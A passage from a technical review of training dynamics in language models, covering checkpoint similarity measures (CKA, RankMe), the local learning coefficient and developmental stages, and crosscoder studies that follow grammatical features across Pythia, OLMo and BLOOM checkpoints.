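| Pythia 1B, three heads with induction selectivity of 50 | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion | Xu |
| OLMo 1B, the same | 10 billion | 23 billion | Xu |
| OLMoE, the same | none available | 20 billion | Xu |
| Pythia 1B, half of all heads are sinks | 80 billion | 300 billion | Xu |
| OLMo 1B, the same | 117 billion | 264 billion | Xu |
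| OLMoE, the same | 104 billion | 419 billion | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B, gives a label to under 20% of prompts without a repeated one | 315 billion | 839 billion | Gao and Gao |

Pythia's induction heads formed before OLMo's under the same criterion, since Pythia's interval ends before OLMo's begins. The intervals for the spread of sinks overlap, so we cannot say in which of the three models it happened first.

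Publishing the values at each checkpoint alongside the dates also helps. Pythia's share of sinks at 80 billion tokens was 46%, just short of the 50% criterion. With a 45% criterion, the onset would fall between 21 and 80 billion tokens instead of 80 and 300 billion.

Each row in the table comes from a single training run, as does each of the 34 models that Olsson and colleagues followed. Onsets can differ between runs that differ only in their seed, so even the ordering of Pythia and OLMo may not hold for other runs of the same models. When several seeds are available, a report should give the interval for each one instead of averaging the curves first. If every run changes suddenly but at a different time, the average rises slowly and doesn't match any individual run, which is the same problem as in set B.

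## Measuring change in the whole network

Researchers can compute a prefix-matching score only if they already know they are looking for induction heads. They can compute other measures without knowing what to look for, such as how similar the activations at two checkpoints are, how many directions the activations occupy, or how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. These measures can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, but they don't identify the heads or neurons behind it.

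### Comparing activations between checkpoints

The simplest comparison runs two checkpoints on the same text and takes the cosine similarity of their activations at the same token:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. But the direction of an activation has no meaning apart from the weights that read it. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model's output stays the same, leaving normalisation aside. Cosine similarity would still show a large change, because every activation now points in a different direction.

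Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains, the idea is to measure how similar each pair of inputs is within one representation, do the same within the other, and then compare the two sets of similarities. Let $X$ be a table of activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of $d$ dimensions, and let $Y$ be the table for the other checkpoint. After subtracting each column's average,

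$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. A rotation changes every activation but none of the dot products between inputs, so it leaves CKA at 1. An invented example with four inputs and two dimensions shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| Input | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2, if rotated | Checkpoint 2, if inputs merge |
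|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Average cosine with checkpoint 1 | | 0 | 0.5 |
| CKA with checkpoint 1 | | 1 | 0.71 |

In the last column, the activations no longer distinguish A from C or B from D. The average cosine is nevertheless higher than after a rotation, which loses no information. Cosine similarity can also be high simply because all the activations share a large offset. For example, adding 10 to the first coordinate of every activation raises the average cosine after the rotation from 0 to 0.995. CKA removes such offsets by subtracting the averages.

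Two checkpoints from one run are easier to compare than two seeds because they share a coordinate system. Training moves from one checkpoint to the next in many small steps, so dimension 500 at step 11,000 usually has much the same role as it did at step 10,000. Cosine similarity is therefore informative over short intervals. Two seeds start from unrelated random weights, so dimension 500 in one run has no particular counterpart in the other. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that several common measures failed to match corresponding layers across seeds, while CKA succeeded.

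However, the axes may not be completely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests this at 29 checkpoints on pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed. It compares how well the two models' axes match before and after random rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

Similarity measurements also depend on which checkpoint is used as the reference. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) compares each layer's attention and MLP activations during training with those at the last checkpoint, in five Pythia models. This similarity must reach 1 at the end, so the informative part is how early it rises. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it shows when the network changes fastest, but only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Activation similarity can also help researchers choose checkpoints for a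 crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned from several checkpoints at once.

CKA can also compare layers within a single checkpoint. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that many layers resemble one another early in pretraining. Later, the layers separate into distinct blocks of similar layers.

### Where CKA misleads

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of a hundred others. Between two checkpoints, the activations along the first direction stay the same, and unrelated values replace those along all the others. The replaced values account for half of the total variance, yet CKA is still 0.99, because a direction's weight in the score grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists related problems: duplicating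 a feature or adding a redundant one changes the score.

This is a serious weakness if the model depends on the low-variance directions, and there is evidence that it does. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tested Pythia-1B on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance barely changed accuracy, from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Keeping only the top ten in OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy from 97% to 16%. A CKA score that mostly reflects the top ten directions would therefore miss most of what the model needs for this task.

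Using too few inputs biases CKA upwards. For two tables of independent random noise, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With the 2,048 dimensions of pythia-1b, that is 0.80 for 500 inputs and 0.09 for 20,000. An unbiased version of CKA, one of several variants in the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), corrects for this. No correction can make up for a narrow sample, though. If the inputs include no computer code, the score doesn't measure how the model's handling of code has changed.

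### Counting the directions in use

A different kind of measure looks at one checkpoint at a time and asks how evenly its activations spread over the available directions. RankMe applies the idea behind Xu's participation ratio for single heads to a whole layer, using the singular values $s_i$ of the centred activation table:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

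The negated sum is the entropy of the shares $p_i$. With four equal singular values, each share is 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$, and RankMe is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, RankMe is about 1.18, so the activations are close to one-dimensional even though they vary in four directions.

Li and colleagues compute the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Xu's ratio also uses squares. Squaring gives large values more weight, which lowers the result in the second example from 1.18 to 1.003. Results computed with and without squaring are therefore not comparable.

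Li and colleagues also use α-ReQ, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ shrink from the largest to the smallest. If they follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

then with $\alpha = 1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth. A higher α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If the power law held exactly over 2,048 dimensions, Li and colleagues' version of RankMe would be about 281 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 5 for $\alpha = 2$. RankMe also depends on the width of the model. With 4,096 dimensions and the same α of 1, it would be about 431. That makes α-ReQ more suitable for comparing models of different sizes.

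Rotating the activations changes neither CKA nor RankMe, so both work across seeds. But neither depends on what the directions represent. A network could replace all its features and keep the same RankMe, though CKA would probably detect the change. RankMe also doesn't count the quantities that the activations encode. *IdEst* (2026) illustrates the difference with a helix, which extends in three dimensions even though a single number fixes the position of a point on it.

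### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked RankMe and α-ReQ through the pretraining of OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web texts and took the last layer's activations at the final token. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the trend in the geometry reversed twice.

In the first phase, called warmup, RankMe collapses. This phase is short and coincides with the learning rate ramping up at the start of training. Models at this stage tend to repeat themselves. After about 5 billion tokens, for example, OLMo 2 7B continued a sentence about a ship by repeating the word "dark".

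In the second phase, called entropy-seeking, RankMe increases two- to threefold and α falls. The model's predictions also come to resemble the statistics of short phrases in the training data. To measure this resemblance in Pythia, Li and colleagues used an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of those stretches were at most five tokens long. Pythia's probabilities correlated most strongly with those of the ∞-gram model towards the end of this phase.

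In the third phase, called compression-seeking, RankMe falls, α rises and the match with phrase statistics levels off or declines slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA happens in this phase and begins abruptly. SciQ accuracy improves throughout the second and third phases.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short-range statistics during the expansion and long-range dependencies during the compression. Their evidence for the second claim is less direct, because TriviaQA tests stored facts as well as the use of context. Its usual all-or-nothing scoring may also explain why scores start to rise abruptly. They also report correlations of −0.64 to −0.89 between SciQ accuracy and RankMe across five Pythia models. However, successive checkpoints are not independent observations, and any two quantities that drift over training will correlate. Li and colleagues describe their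 findings as primarily correlational.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model, a linear network that sorts inputs into classes. Frequent classes separate first, and the network then becomes more confident about them, which raises the effective rank. When the rare classes finally separate, the network has no spare dimensions, so it reuses the existing directions. A direction's singular value grows in proportion to its current size, so the dominant direction grows fastest and the effective rank falls. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the network had enough dimensions for every class, or when it was trained on squared error instead of the usual loss. In language models, too, some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the residual stream, but it is unknown whether the same mechanism causes the phases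 in a deep transformer.

The number of phases also depends on when training stops. OLMo 2 7B shows signs of further expansion and compression late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens. Logic Before Language finds a pattern consistent with the last two phases in separately trained models, but the transition happens at different times in different layers, so a single date for the whole network would be misleading. Li and colleagues had only one run of each model. They also see the phases in models below 1 billion parameters, so the PolyPythias could be used to test whether the phases recur across seeds.

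*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) uses "compression" in a different sense, measuring how much information the representations retain about the input. On that measure, OLMo 2 7B's representations first expand and then compress, while the 1B model's expand but don't approach the theoretical optimum for compression. Li and colleagues find a compression phase in the 1B model. The two results are compatible because variance can concentrate in fewer directions without the model discarding information.

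### Geometry during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then measured RankMe through the three fine-tuning stages of Tülu 3.1, an assistant that Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

The fall coincided with less varied output. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems in a set of competition mathematics problems than the DPO model did when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good answers more likely and some rarer solutions less likely.

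In a separate experiment on supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on two different datasets and used another language model to compare the resulting assistants. The win rate of the assistant trained on the less suitable dataset fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on, so later checkpoints were more sensitive to the choice of data. Later checkpoints also had a higher RankMe, which is hard to reconcile with a final phase of compression unless the 1B model enters another expansion late in pretraining.

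Each stage of Tülu's training uses different data as well as a different objective, so these results don't show that the objective alone caused the change in geometry. The size of the measured change also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on time series. The model's effective rank fell moderately on time series, but on text it fell from about 165 to 25 as the model lost its ability to predict text.

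### The shape of the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. Around any good setting of the weights there are others that do almost as well, and the local learning coefficient measures how quickly their number shrinks as we raise the standard. Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

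$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (Some landscapes add a logarithmic factor.) Take a network with one weight and a loss of $w^2$. The loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For a loss of $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. If we make $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10.

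A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same. Such a landscape is called degenerate. The coefficient also serves as a measure of complexity, since a solution that works for many settings of the weights needs less precise tuning. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar measure of flatness, but it cannot distinguish the minimum of $w^4$ from a weight that has no effect, because the second derivative is zero in both cases. The coefficient is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also says that deriving a network's effective dimension from the Hessian has a weak theoretical basis.

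Nobody can compute the volume directly for millions of weights. Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling instead. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes small gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty keeps the weights close to the starting point. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the surroundings are flat, the noise does little damage and the estimate is low. We can check the formula on the two examples, ignoring the penalty. For $w^2$, the loss of the samples averages $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives 1/2. For $w^4$, it averages $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4.

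The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, but a network in the middle of training is not at one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports stable estimates throughout training when the penalty was strong enough. Because the estimates depend on settings like the penalty's strength, changes in the coefficient during one run are more informative than its absolute value.

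### Developmental stages

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect stages. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately $n\ell + \lambda \ln n$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 30. The simple solution has the lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 20,000, after which the complex one does. Learning should therefore jump from simple solutions to complex ones as data accumulates. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. They smoothed the curve of the estimated coefficient over training and placed a stage boundary wherever it briefly levelled off.

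Hoogland and colleagues did this for two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned regression from context. Each of its inputs was a series of examples $(x, y)$ that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the next $y$. They divided each training run into stages and looked for changes in structure or behaviour that matched those stages.

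| Model | Steps | Change that coincides with the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three and four tokens and begins to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve with context |
| Language | after 17,000 | None found |
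| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | after 320,000 | None found |

Between steps 900 and 6,500, before the stages named after the induction circuit, the heads that later formed the circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream. Their attention patterns did not yet show induction.

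The coefficient sometimes fell during training, in the language model while its previous-token heads were developing and in the regression model during the third and fourth stages. The weights that went to zero may explain part of the fall in the regression model, because the output no longer depends on many of the parameters connected to them. The fall in the language model has no clear explanation. Theories in which a network moves through increasingly complex solutions don't predict either fall.

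Hoogland and colleagues report similar stages with other seeds. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training passes through a few hidden states and infers the state at each point from statistics of the run. Runs with different data orders passed through the same states but spent different amounts of time in each. However, the paper fits the states to all the runs jointly, which makes it easier to find them in every run.

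Later work by Wang and others (2025), which Hoogland and colleagues cite, measures the coefficient for one part of the network at a time and on different kinds of data. If the sampling varies only one attention head's weights, researchers can trace a change in the coefficient to that head. This shows where the change happened but loses some of the advantage of measuring the whole network.

### Can the coefficient predict a change?

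In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective. Researchers find a transition in a completed run and then match it to a known event. The survey reports that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Matching after the fact is also easier than it looks, because researchers can try many structural and behavioural measures, and some of them are likely to change in any given stage. Hoogland and colleagues say in their paper's title that degeneracy "drives" development, but in the discussion they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

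Their paper partly answers this. The measures that Nanda and colleagues used for the addition network required a full account of the finished circuit. The coefficient can detect a change without one, so it could in principle be used to monitor a training run in progress. But detecting a change as it happens is different from predicting it, and stage boundaries are drawn partly in retrospect, because a smoothed curve shows a clear plateau only once there are measurements on both sides of it.

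In a prospective test, researchers would fix the plateau criterion in advance and apply it to a new run using only the checkpoints saved so far. They would write down which ability should appear next, and by which step, before testing for it. The same standard applies to other early-warning signals. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour are retrospective, including those that rely on measures of a known circuit.

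## Following a feature across checkpoints

CKA and RankMe can show that a layer has changed, but not what it has begun to represent. For that, researchers try to follow individual features. A feature is a single direction in activation space, or one unit of a learned dictionary, that responds to an identifiable property. Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns at step 2,000 of a Pythia run, and another does so at step 100,000. Whether they are the same feature depends on what has to stay the same:

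- Direction. Both features point the same way in the residual stream.
- Inputs. Both features activate on the same tokens.
- Effect. Both features change the output in the same way, for example by making "are" more probable than "is".

These criteria can disagree. Rotating the residual stream and the weights together changes every direction but leaves the inputs and effects the same. The effect can also reverse while the input and directions stay the same, as in an experiment on Pythia 1B. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran the step-1,000 checkpoint on "The keys to the cabinet" and kept the vector from which the model computes its prediction. They then applied two versions of the readout, the matrix that turns this vector into a score for each possible next token. The readout from step 1,000 gives the wrong verb, "is", a higher score than "are". The readout from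 the end of training, applied to the same vector, gives "are" the higher score.

The effect criterion also leaves out most of what an activation contains. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, decomposed activations at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven models, including three Pythias and OLMo 1B. They weighted each direction between 0 and 1 (a soft mask) and rebuilt the activation from the weighted directions. A mask fitted to reproduce the activation typically kept 73.0% of the total possible weight, while one fitted to preserve the model's predictions kept only 6.6%. With the second mask, the rebuilt activations had an error equal to 96% of the variance, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The study used one token position per text, so later attention heads could have recovered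 some of the lost information from the other positions if those stayed intact.

Bernas and colleagues also tried to rebuild the final checkpoint's activations from directions found at earlier ones, using a learned map between the two. This used 28.6% of the weight and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The earlier activations therefore contain much of what the final model needs, although the learned map may contribute to this result. The masks test whole sets of directions, so they don't show which early feature became which late one.

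### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A layer of Pythia 1B has 2,048 dimensions, but it can represent many more properties than that, because only a few are relevant to any one token. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation $x$ from a small number of them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

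ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most entries of $f$ are zero for any given token. Each nonzero entry measures how strongly its feature is active, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty that favours using few features.

It is hard to follow a feature by training a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and matching the features afterwards. Each dictionary numbers its features arbitrarily, and matching by direction fails if the directions have rotated. He and colleagues also point out that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. If a feature is missing from a later checkpoint's dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the dictionary may not have found it.

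A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, ran each checkpoint $c$ on the same text and trained a crosscoder on the resulting activations $x_c$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\|W^c_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

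Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all checkpoints share the feature activations $f$. Feature $i$ can therefore have a different direction and strength at each checkpoint. The second term of the loss, an L1 penalty, grows with each feature's contribution. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks the feature's decoder vector at that checkpoint towards zero.

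The crosscoder treats two directions at different checkpoints as one feature if the same pattern of activation over tokens can describe both. Even if the network gradually broadened a single direction during training, from responding only to "men" to responding to all plural nouns, the crosscoder would have to use two units, one that fades and one that grows.

The relative decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present at two checkpoints:

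$$\text{relative decoder norm}_i = \frac{\|W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\|}{\|W^{c_1}_{\text{dec},i}\| + \|W^{c_2}_{\text{dec},i}\|}$$

The formula above gives 0 for a feature found only at the first checkpoint, 0.5 for one equally strong at both, and 1 for one found only at the second. Another version divides the difference between the norms by the larger norm, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. For norms of 1 and 3, the first version gives 0.75 and the second 0.83, so a threshold chosen for one cannot be used unchanged with the other.

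The norm doesn't show whether the model uses the feature for a particular task. For this, Bayazit and colleagues introduced the relative indirect effect. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero, so it is positive if the feature helps the model choose the right verb. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

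$$\text{relative indirect effect}^{\,c}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}^c_i|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}^{c'}_i|}$$

For a feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, the sum is 1.0, so the scores are also 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Effects of 1, 3 and 6 give the same scores, so only the original values show whether a feature matters much. The scores also don't show changes of sign, because the formula uses absolute values. A feature that first favours the wrong verb and later the right one can score the same as a feature that favours the right one throughout.

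Bayazit and colleagues also set any average effect below 0.1 to zero. If the first effect in the example were 0.09, the scores would become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the feature would appear absent at the first checkpoint.

Ablating thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method computes the slope of $m$ at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the change in activation. The same few passes through the model give an estimate for every feature.

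### Agreement features in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues applied these measures to subject-verb agreement in the 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo 1 and BLOOM. To choose checkpoints, they plotted accuracy on agreement tests next to the average cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, and looked for shifts in either. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. They selected those two checkpoints, one at 1 billion tokens, and one near the end of training, at 286 billion. They chose four checkpoints for each of the other models in the same way.

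For each model, they trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs of checkpoints and on the last three together. Every crosscoder had 16,384 features and learned from about 400 million tokens of text that matched the model's training data. To test reconstruction, they replaced the middle layer's output with the crosscoder's version and measured how much the model's loss increased. The table gives the increases in nats for the three-checkpoint crosscoders.

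| Model | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.03 (1 billion tokens) | 0.16 (4 billion) | 0.54 (286 billion) |
| OLMo 1B | 0.12 (4 billion) | 0.18 (33 billion) | 0.43 (3,048 billion) |
| BLOOM 1B | 0.13 (6 billion) | 0.20 (55 billion) | 0.22 (341 billion) |

The small increases in loss at the early checkpoints are misleading, because an early model already predicts badly and a poor reconstruction can't make it much worse. Bayazit and colleagues attribute these small increases to the high original loss. A fairer test would compare each increase with the increase from replacing the layer's output by its average. If that replacement raised the early Pythia model's loss by only 0.05, for instance, an increase of 0.03 with the crosscoder would mean that it had missed more than half of what mattered. The late increases are also a concern. For the final Pythia model,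 an increase of 0.54 nats means that the probability of the actual next token falls by a factor of 1.7 on average, so the dictionary lacks a good deal of what the model uses.

The researchers then took the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and described what activated them, without seeing the relative scores. These are some of the features from the three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder.

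| Responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

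The "-ans" feature fades, the preposition feature appears late, and the compound-noun feature matters only in the middle, so comparing just the first and last checkpoints would have missed it. Other features persist. In OLMo, a feature for plural nouns after words like "most" and "some" has nearly equal scores at 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens.

Some of these results recur in separately trained crosscoders. Based on the triplet scores, the "-ans" feature should score 0.33 / (0.53 + 0.33) = 0.38 at 4 billion tokens when compared with 1 billion alone. The crosscoder trained on just those two checkpoints has a feature with the same description and a score of 0.37. The scores agree less closely for "woman", where 0.15 was expected and 0.28 was found.

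Bayazit and colleagues conclude that Pythia moves from detecting particular words and endings to detecting broader grammatical classes, and that new features keep forming after accuracy levels off. OLMo follows a similar course over a longer period. The trend has exceptions. Two of the nine features most specific to the final Pythia checkpoint detect line breaks, and OLMo also has several late line-break features.

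To validate the relative indirect effect, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, at both checkpoints of a pair. They then checked whether the relative indirect effect ranked the features in the same order as the ratio of the measured ablation effects. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the relative decoder norm. The norm's lowest correlation was 0.316, on a Pythia task at the 128-million-token and 1-billion-token checkpoints.

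This is good evidence that the gradient estimates match real ablations of the dictionary's features, but weaker evidence that these features are the units the network itself uses, because both measurements start from the same dictionary.

### From one language to several

BLOOM learned from text in many languages, so Bayazit and colleagues could also test whether its features become less tied to a single language. Many early features were specific to one language. One feature at 550 million tokens responded to the French conjunction "et", and one at 6 billion responded to main verbs in English only. The 6- and 55-billion-token checkpoints shared a feature for words meaning "boss" in five languages, possibly because that noun is common in the test sentences. A feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" had nearly equal scores at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens.

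They also counted how many of the ten most important agreement features each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion, and clearly higher at 341 billion. The features changed between the last two checkpoints even though accuracy stayed similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the ones Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

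The individual examples are less clear than the counts. One feature largely specific to the 6-billion-token checkpoint detects plural nouns in six languages, so at least one general, cross-lingual feature existed early and then faded. Of the six features most specific to the 341-billion-token checkpoint in the French and English test, five have no description and the other detects punctuation. The low overlap for Hindi may also come partly from the crosscoder. Its training text was 35% English and only 2% Hindi, so learning Hindi features would have done little to lower its training loss, though BLOOM itself learned from a similar mixture.

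### When most features form

Bayazit and colleagues compared at most three checkpoints at a time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They studied middle layers of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger.

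They found two main groups of features. Initialisation features are present at step 0, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Emergent features start to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, and peak at many different times. Some form abruptly and others gradually. Most last for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of the checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so an emergent feature that lasts this long must survive almost to the end of training.

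Ge and colleagues also report that most features point in nearly perpendicular directions before and after step 1,000. If so, matching features by direction would fail across that point. But the measurement covers emergent features, whose decoder vectors are close to zero before step 1,000. The direction of such a short vector may be mostly noise, so some of the apparent rotation could reflect the absence of the feature. After step 1,000, where this problem is smaller, directions change more slowly and stay recognisably similar until the end of training.

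Other evidence points to a real reorganisation at about this time. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the readout matrix, which requires the model's weights but no text. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used probes instead of a dictionary. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 1B, they trained probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech, and measured how much more the loss gradient concentrated on the directions each probe used than on those used by a probe trained on random labels.

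In the 1B model, this concentration mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for the grammatical and semantic properties. The peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 9 of the 12 properties in the 1B model and for 11 in the 410M model. Training may therefore act on these properties somewhat before the crosscoder's emergent features become visible. Wang and colleagues fitted new probes at every checkpoint, so their study follows each property by the researcher's label, and the property's direction can change between checkpoints.

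More complex features tend to form later, but the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Known types of feature appeared in a clearer order. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which activate when a pair of tokens is about to repeat, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. This is much later than the induction heads that Xu found in Pythia 1B, at least one of which was strong by step 1,000. The two results concern different models and different objects, and a head can attend to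 the right position before the residual stream has a separate feature for each kind of repetition.

### A statistical phase before the features?

Ge and colleagues suggest that training has two phases, a statistical one and a feature-learning one. In the first, the model learns how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly match these frequencies, and its loss approaches the lowest value that the frequencies alone allow. Most features form only after this, in the second phase.

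They also measured how much the features overlap in activation space. With $d_i$ for the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ for the same vector scaled to length 1, its dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

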